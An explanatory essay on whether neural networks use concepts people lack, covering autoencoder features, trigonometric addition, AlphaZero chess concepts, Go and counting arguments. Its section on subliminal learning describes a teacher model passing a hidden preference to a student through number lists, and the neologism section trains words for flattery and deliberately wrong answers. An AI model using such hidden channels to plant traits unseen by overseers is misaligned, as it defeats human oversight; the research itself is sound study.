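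Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how an autoencoder's training penalty can produce an artifact that looks like a concept nobody has. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Because the penalty favours using fewer features, the "short" feature may also come to represent the initial S. The S feature then responds to words that start with S, except "short". The paper also reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start.

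### What the autoencoder leaves out

The features an autoencoder finds don't capture all of a layer's activity. Engels and colleagues call the difference between the real activations and the autoencoder's copy "dark matter". They could predict about half of it with a linear function of the original activations, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

The predictable part shrank as autoencoders got larger, which suggests that it contains features a larger autoencoder would find. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, as long as the number of active features was held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and descriptions of its features were about 5 percentage points less accurate. The unpredictable part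 therefore probably contains fewer undiscovered features of the kind that autoencoders look for. It isn't just noise, though, because adding either part back to the autoencoder's copy improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Later work suggests that the omissions matter even more when researchers replace parts of many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer language model. In every layer, researchers replaced one of the two main kinds of component with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer computes. The altered model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Small errors can build up from layer to layer, so this result doesn't mean that half of the model's concepts were missing.

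The missing activity could include concepts that people lack, or familiar concepts in a form that the method handles badly. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which an autoencoder that looks for separate straight directions may describe poorly.

### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models with six to eight billion weights also represent numbers with circles. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

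Each model represents a number a approximately by its position on a line and on four circles:

$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100 .$$

The circles work like dials. On the dial with T = 10, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, so 27 points to 7 and 38 points to 8. Adding the two rotations gives one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of the sum, 65. The dial with T = 100 points to 65, the one with T = 2 shows that the sum is odd, and the one with T = 5 shows that it is a multiple of five. Each dial has the same reading for 65 and 165, but the two numbers have different positions on the line.

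To test whether GPT-J uses these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activations with those of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. When they reconstructed the original activations from only the nine values in the formula, the score rose by up to 7.21. Reconstructing them from a nine-term polynomial in the original number raised it by 3.09. Early and middle layers copy the two numbers' dial positions to the end of the sum, the next few layers produce the dial positions for the answer, and the last layers turn these into a token. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' dial positions.

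This is an unfamiliar way of computing a familiar concept. The concept of number came from the training text, but the method of adding by rotation probably did not, since hardly anyone explains addition that way. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits also repeat with periods of 10 and 100, as the wheels of a mechanical odometer do, so even the method is not very alien. It also isn't universal, since the formula worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, and models that read each digit separately, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need additional steps.

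### Categories with a different internal structure

Language models might also sort familiar things into categories that people don't use. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* with 1,049 items from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the activations that more than 40 models produced for these words into as many groups as there were human categories. Agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

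The models differed more from people in how they arranged items within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's activations reflected this, "robin" would be closer than "penguin" to "bird". For most models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 at the input layer. It was 0.38 for BERT, an older model designed to analyse text.

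Shani and colleagues also found that the models' groups compressed the items more efficiently than the human categories did. They measured efficiency by adding two numbers, where a lower total means better compression. The first is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. If eight animals are split into two groups of four, for example, this is 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. The second is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. Very small groups increase the first number, while very large ones increase the second by putting dissimilar items together.

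However, the comparison favours the models. The k-means algorithm chooses groups to minimise the same distances that the score penalises, whereas people did not create categories such as "furniture" to fit a language model's activations. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's efficiency and its results on a broad test of knowledge, and suggest that human categories are built for flexible reasoning rather than compactness.

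The pattern appeared in many kinds of model. But it consists of familiar categories with an unfamiliar internal structure rather than new categories. A group that cuts across human categories might be a useful concept that nobody has thought of, or it might be a bad group. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether it helps predict anything.

### A preference for cats, hidden in numbers

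One of these cases is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on these numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, and may begin its answer with "Purrfect!", although the numbers never mention cats.

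Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Retraining the teacher to prefer cats, for example, changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to copy those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to prefer cats too. If this explanation is right, only a near-identical model can pick up the preference from the numbers.

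Later experiments partly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a teacher in the OLMo family of models to a student in the Qwen family. The student named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, but it was much weaker. They used small models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million weights, and tried many training settings. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, and compared this with the likelihood for control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

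| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
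| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the message is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random lists that kept only these frequencies. In Pythia models, the random lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced 5–36%, so more of the message there must be in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt. A person could find the difference in frequencies by counting, but would have no way to know that it stood for cats.

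The student acquires a familiar concept. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a preference for one colour extends to similar colours, as one would expect if the student had acquired something like the ordinary concept. Only the link between the numbers and the preference is unfamiliar, and it is mostly peculiar to closely related models. It may help to predict what a particular teacher prefers, but not facts about cats.

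### Why unnamed concepts may seem rare

All three cases involve concepts that people already have, because the researchers started with addition, a list of human categories and a favourite animal. They could recognise the models' odd behaviour only because they knew what to compare it with, as the researchers who analysed SciNet did with the pendulum.

Some researchers exclude unnamed concepts by definition. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts as attributes that people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. In their survey of the field, they judge that researchers have underexplored concepts that matter to a model's computations but fit human categories poorly.

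A biased search could make concepts without human names look rare even if they were common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 concepts, half of them unnamed, and that researchers identify 80% of the named ones but only 5% of the unnamed ones. They would find 400 named concepts and 25 unnamed ones, so 94% of their list would have names. For a second model with only a tenth of its 1,000 concepts unnamed, the figure would be 99%. The two lists would look similar, although the first model would have five times as many unnamed concepts.

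Unnamed concepts may still be uncommon. A convincing example would be a feature that reappears in separately trained autoencoders, improves the model's predictions on new text, and that people still can't explain after studying many passages that activate it. Requiring the feature to reappear helps to exclude artifacts, but it may also exclude some of the best candidates. According to Barez and colleagues, the features that reappear tend to be frequent ones with clear meanings, while rare or specialised features vary from one autoencoder to the next.

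## Can people learn concepts that machines find?

By Freiesleben's definition, a network's concept becomes a human concept as soon as one researcher has learned to use it and can explain it to a colleague. The cues that ophthalmologists learned for telling men's retinas from women's became human concepts in this way.

Such cases do not refute Freiesleben's speculation, which is about concepts that people do not use, whether or not they could learn them. They do affect what the speculation would mean if true. If people could learn nearly all of the unused concepts, the difference in numbers would only reflect their limited time and attention, but it would be permanent if many of the concepts were beyond anyone's grasp.

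### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became much better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

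Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one of the network's layers, as in TCAV. They also assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because a concept is more strongly present in it. If z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of a rejected one, they looked for the v that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t .$$

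The researchers minimised the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which leaves most entries at zero, so the concept depends on few units. Without a minimum margin between the two sides of the inequality, v = 0 would be a solution. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't need anyone to supply examples of the concept. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 61% of the points.

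Many of the resulting directions were uninteresting because they represented ideas people already had or fitted only a single position. The researchers first filtered them by testing whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on these positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

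The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected AlphaZero's activations for positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

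The novelty filter shows that a concept is poorly represented in a sample of human games, but not that no player knows it. A grandmaster might know an idea and rarely get the chance to use it. As a rough proxy for the number of concepts, the researchers also counted the independent directions that each set of games occupied. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 and the human games 7,857. This 5% difference is much smaller than the large surplus Freiesleben has in mind, but it isn't good evidence against him, because a direction need not be a concept and the count covers only directions that one network can represent.

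### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the study had all won world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts and went through three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation in words and no sign of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

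| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the 13 results vary too much for the standard error to be that small. The usual formula gives at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement, though much weaker than the published standard error would imply.

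It is less clear that the grandmasters improved because they had learned these particular concepts. In the second phase they saw that the right move was often strange, which might have led them to consider strange moves more seriously in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, could have settled the question, but the study didn't include one.

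In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Several moves later, White can come out ahead by giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero sacrifices a pawn that shelters its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four new ones afterwards.

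Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece are both familiar ideas in chess, but AlphaZero's choice of when to combine them seems new. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they concede that this may not capture all of it and that what the two puzzles have in common isn't obvious. So the grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words. Whether it counts as human depends on what Freiesleben means by communicating about a concept. The grandmaster could not say what the concept is, but could pass it on by showing someone the puzzles, as AlphaZero's researchers did.

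The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that a network could learn from a few examples and taught them to some of the best players in the world. The 97.6% that they discarded includes directions that were familiar or useless, so it isn't the share of concepts that people can't learn.

### New words for machine concepts

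If a concept is hard to describe, it might help to give it a name. Hewitt and colleagues, who start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, propose coining new words for machine concepts. They point out that without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and that having the word also lets us form combinations like "houseboat". A successful word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. They add that people can name a concept without understanding it, and can only learn concepts fairly close to what they already know.

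In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add such words to a language model. A model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request for an answer of the new kind, and an answer of that kind. If the word was meant to stand for flattery, the example answers were flattering. Training made these answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely.

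They did this for seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples each, and tested the new words on 100 other questions. They then asked the model for synonyms of each new word and for descriptions of the answers it called for. A second model condensed the descriptions into a single instruction. A model's description of its own behaviour could easily be wrong, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether it had the same effect. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

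| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, although the model had never seen a description of what the words were for. However, a description can pass this test by producing the right behaviour without capturing the concept. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters. Such replies will certainly be wrong, but a person who read the description might not realise that the concept was simply "wrong".

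Some of the synonyms would mislead a person. In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, and one of the synonyms Gemma gave for it was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. But brevity is a familiar concept, and anyone can learn its link to the word "lack" by being told about it. Only the link is strange, like the one between lists of numbers and a preference for cats.

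Another of their concepts is closer to something that people lack. The researchers trained a word to stand for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property that nobody could judge reliably by reading. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a word can carry a concept of this kind from one model to another. The experiment had no human learners, but researchers could test whether people can learn such a concept by giving volunteers the model's description and asking them to pick, from pairs of new answers, the one that Gemini rates as more probable.

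### Ten years of Go with superhuman programs

The grandmasters studied a few dozen positions, but professional Go players have learned from superhuman programs for years. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in 2016, and programs of similar strength became publicly available the following year.

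Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used the program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after KataGo's own choice. The smaller the difference, the better the move. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Typical moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning, and these gains accumulate over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), using 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, also found that moves improved after the programs' release.

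Players' novel moves also improved. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game on record. These moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

Better moves could come from new understanding or from memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves made right after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games are already unique by move 21.

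These tests rule out the possibility that players are only reciting whole games, but players could still have memorised smaller patterns. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard sequences played in the corners of the board, counting the first eight moves in each corner. The most popular sequence after the programs' release had hardly appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most common sequences together rose from 8–13% of the total to as much as 37%. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later parts of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home. Since a board has four corners, a position at move 21 can be new as a whole even if the players have memorised what to do in every corner. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be another good move that a player remembers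 from studying with a program.

The strongest players changed their openings the most. By 2021, the ten most popular corner sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the programs show which moves are good but not why, so it takes a very good player to work out the reasons and find the right follow-up. That is plausible, but the top players may instead have spent more time memorising.

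Players disagree about how much they have gained. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues that Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect on human performance. Michelle Kim's article *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (2026) reports that professionals now train to copy the programs' moves even when the reasoning behind them remains mysterious. In a passage that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum, the article adds that even top players do not understand all the moves, and one player says that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension."

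The programs are still far stronger than people. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He lost the first game badly but won the other two, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But the need for a head start doesn't show how many concepts people lack, because KataGo also examines far more continuations than a person can.

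A better test of understanding would use positions in which a familiar AI move is a mistake because of stones elsewhere on the board. Players who had only memorised the move would tend to play it anyway, while those who understood its purpose would more often notice that it no longer worked.

### Understanding AI proofs

Mathematicians have an advantage over Go players, because a proof sets out the reasons for its conclusion. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026, with a version that the program Lean can check step by step. The conjecture implies that the standard approximations for many optimisation problems are extremely hard to improve on, even slightly. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered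 the proof's construction completely new. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), also by Aaronson, reports that Lean had certified another AI proof and that human experts had worked through it and understood it. That proof limits how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on most random inputs. So people can understand at least some ideas that AI systems found first. But following a proof is not quite the same as acquiring a new concept. Mathematicians would clearly have acquired one if they began to use the Unique Games construction on other problems. People can also learn little from these proofs about what a network uses internally, since the system had to express its result in steps that a person or another program could check.

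### Concepts too spread out to hold in mind

Some useful features might be impossible to learn because they combine too many small contributions. In the earlier example of 900 faint cues, a person who managed to track 25 of them would lose most of the advantage over guessing. No shorter rule would recover that advantage, because the cues are independent and equally useful.

It isn't known whether real networks have many concepts like this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations." However, the lower accuracy doesn't show what has replaced the familiar concepts.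 The deeper layers might combine them into a choice of move and discard the details, or they might contain new concepts that a good player could learn.

The grandmasters didn't improve on five of the 13 concepts, but that isn't much evidence either. There were only about four puzzles per concept before and after, so a single lucky guess or an unusually hard puzzle could account for the lack of improvement.

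Stronger evidence that some concepts are too distributed for people to learn would require a concept that improves predictions on new data. A network should also be able to learn it from a modest number of examples, which would show that the examples contain enough information. Experts would then study the concept for months, with feedback and the best available explanations, while a control group studied unrelated examples. If the experts did no better than the control group, this would support the view that the concept is too distributed to learn. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers also found that every rule simple enough for a person to learn lost most of the concept's predictive value. Without that finding, people might still be able to learn the concept from a better teacher.

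Even then, people could use the concept with the help of a computer, as doctors already use and discuss risk scores that they could not calculate in their heads. If this is enough to make a concept human, researchers could turn any feature into a human concept by naming it and writing a program to compute it, without anyone learning to recognise it. Freiesleben's definition doesn't clearly exclude this. His speculation is about human minds, and not just about which programs people have written, only if "use" means applying a concept without such help.

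## Are there more useful concepts than human ones?

Without a rule for what counts as one concept, nobody can say whether the concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do. Several rules seem reasonable, and for a single label they give counts of useful features ranging from at most a hundred to far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

### Counting every category

Suppose a shop describes each item by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has laces, is knitted or comes in pairs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. Under the broadest definition, any set of these combinations is a category. Each combination can be in a category or not, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ categories, or about 10³⁰⁸.

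Most of these categories are useless for predicting any particular label. Suppose that all the combinations are equally common and that half of them have the label "shoe". The correlation between a random category and this label averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. Only about 6 categories in 10,000 reach a correlation of 0.1, which is more than three standard deviations above zero, but that still leaves about 10³⁰⁵ useful categories.

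If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had a million concepts that nobody else had, there would be 10¹⁷ human concepts. By this rule, Freiesleben's speculation is true by a huge margin, even in a world where things have only ten attributes. But it is also trivial, because the rule counts slight variations on the same category as separate concepts. For example, switching ten of the 1,024 combinations in or out of the category "shoe" gives a category that agrees with the original 99% of the time and predicts almost as well, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to do this.

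The problem with treating all categories as equal is that any two things are then as similar as any other two, as Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. Among n different things, any two belong together in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² categories, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out. A duckling and a swan therefore share as many categories as two swans do, and Watanabe named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a more general theorem that also covers Goodman's "grue" emeralds.

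If similarity depends on the number of shared properties, and every category is a property, then everything is equally similar to everything else. Blumson avoids this conclusion in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* by giving more weight to properties that are more natural or important. Peter Gärdenfors, whom Blumson quotes, calls properties in this broad sense "totally worthless" for cognitive science.

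The same problem affects prediction. Someone who knows which of 1,023 combinations belong to a category has no information about the one remaining combination, because two categories fit what they know, one that includes it and one that doesn't. People and networks can generalise only because they prefer some categories to others, so a useful count of categories has to leave most of them out.

### Counting features that do not overlap

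One way to get rid of near-copies is to count only features that are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose there are m of them, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and let cᵢ be the correlation of feature fᵢ with the label y, coded as +1 and −1 with equal probability. The best weighted sum of these features uses the correlations as weights, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y-\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i f_i\Big)^2\Big]=1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i^2 .$$

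An average squared error cannot be negative, so if features are uncorrelated with each other, their squared correlations with a label add up to at most 1 (Bessel's inequality). A feature with a correlation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so at most 100 such features can have a correlation that high with the same label.

The squared correlations of uncorrelated features with a label can sum to at most 1, and the features people use count towards that total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people recognise shoes by five uncorrelated features, each with a correlation of 0.4. Their squares sum to 0.8, which leaves room for up to 20 unfamiliar features with a correlation of 0.1. If the five correlations were 0.44 instead, there would be room for only three. So whether unfamiliar features could outnumber familiar ones depends on how well people already predict the label. It also depends on the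 minimum correlation a feature needs to count as useful, because lowering that from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on all features from 100 to 10,000.

The limit applies to each label separately, and other labels can have other useful features. In the shop with ten attributes, at most 1,023 features can all be uncorrelated with one another, whatever the label. Photographs can differ in many more ways, so the corresponding limit is too high to matter in practice.

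This rule can limit the number of features, but it does not determine which ones they are. Suppose that the height and width of a shop's boxes are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then height plus width and height minus width are also uncorrelated, and they contain the same information. One person might describe the boxes by height and width, another by size and elongation. A network could instead use two other mixtures of these measurements that have no names.

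### Nine hundred cues or one concept?

Requiring features to be uncorrelated excludes many useful ones. Two cues that both predict shoes will usually be somewhat correlated because they both tend to appear on shoes. The 900 faint cues from the earlier example are independent once the label is known, but across shoes and sweaters together, each pair has a correlation of about 0.01.

If we require only independence given the label, all 900 cues count, and there is no upper limit on how many there could be. But each new cue adds less than the one before. In this example, the average of m cues explains the following share of the variation in the label:

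$$\frac{m}{m+100}.$$

The first 100 cues explain 50%, the next 100 add about 17 percentage points, and going from 900 to 1,000 adds only 0.9. By then the earlier cues nearly determine the label, so a new one is mostly redundant.

| What counts as one | How many can have a correlation of about 0.1 with one label |
|---|---|
| Any category in the shop with ten attributes | About 10³⁰⁵ |
| A feature uncorrelated with the others | At most 100 |
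| A feature independent of the others once the label is known | No limit |

Someone could also say that the 900 cues amount to a single concept, just as 900 thermometers in a room all measure one temperature. That seems right if the cues are useful only for telling shoes from sweaters. If one cue also predicted how long an item would last and another predicted whether it was waterproof, counting those two separately would make more sense. Counting concepts therefore requires knowing what else each feature is useful for, which researchers rarely test.

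### Why people might have missed most of them

The speculation that some concepts are more useful than human ones rests on the limits of human concepts. Our senses pick up only some of what instruments can measure. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, and a concept has to be fairly easy to explain to spread. Our brains also evolved to deal with food, danger and other people. A particular balance of forty proteins in the blood might predict a disease, for example, but nobody could see it, remember it or easily describe it, and none of our ancestors needed to know about it.

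Human concepts also change with people's needs. Freiesleben points out that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that we no longer understand. Some of those lost concepts would presumably still help to predict where a deer will run. If so, they are useful concepts that people do not use today, even though people once understood them easily.

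There are also many things to predict. Bessel's inequality sets a limit for each label, so a new label can bring useful features that didn't help with the old ones. People have tried to predict only a small fraction of what they could measure. The protein levels in a blood sample, for example, might be related to thousands of outcomes that no doctor has looked at. This is probably the strongest reason to take the speculation seriously, because it requires only that people have not had the time or a reason to look for the unused concepts, which need not be strange or difficult. It does not show how many there are, however, since the same few features might predict most of the outcomes.

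### A long tail of rare patterns

Research on scaling, the study of how networks improve as they grow, suggests one way to estimate how many patterns there are to learn. As language models get larger, their average loss falls along a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this curve is the sum of many small jumps. On their account, predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The probability that a given prediction depends on the k-th most common quantum is

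$$p_k\;\propto\;k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

and the loss that remains after a network has learned the first n quanta is proportional to n^(−α).

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task made of 500 parity problems, some much more common than others. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more of the problems, roughly in order of frequency. The networks learned each problem fairly suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly.

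Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. With a value this small, rare quanta matter a great deal. A network would have to learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its remaining loss. Even after learning a million, it would lack the relevant one for about 30% of predictions.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also describes a search for the quanta. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values are compatible but have very different implications. If −1.24 is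 right, a network with a million quanta would lack the one it needed for only about 3% of predictions.

If people have concepts only for the common patterns, the rare ones could supply a huge number of useful concepts that nobody uses. However, this theory assumes an endless list of quanta, so they would outnumber any finite set of human concepts whatever the data looked like. Michaud and colleagues also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives the theory some support by deriving a similar distribution of subtasks from a model of the data instead of assuming one, but it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

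A smooth scaling curve is not good evidence for discrete quanta, because other theories predict it too. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data from just two properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The other is how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched the results for models trained on two collections of text.

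Rare patterns can also be familiar. The postcode of a small village is useful for very few predictions, but the villagers know it. Since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, most of the rare facts in it were known to at least one person, which is enough for Freiesleben's definition. However, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta researchers find often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret. Some of those might be unfamiliar concepts, but the grouping method is crude because it assumes that each token depends on a single quantum, which Michaud and colleagues consider unlikely. A long tail in data that people did not write, such as measurements of proteins or the weather, would be better evidence for the speculation.

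### People can combine concepts without limit

A critic could reply that people already have all the concepts they need, because they can build new ones from old ones. Someone who understands the ten attributes in the shop, along with "and", "or" and "not", can describe any of the 10³⁰⁸ categories by listing its members: "knitted, with laces and sold in pairs, or leather, without laces and sold singly, or…". Blumson makes the related point that if we noticed a property nobody had noticed before, we could introduce a word for it.

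Freiesleben's definition counts a concept as human only if someone uses it. Counting every concept that people could describe would include every category in the shop, and the speculation would go from trivially true to trivially false. But nobody has ever used most of these categories, and nobody could, because most have no short description. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one category in a thousand can have one in any given language, even one invented for the purpose. For a typical category, a person would have to look up each item in a list of hundreds of combinations.

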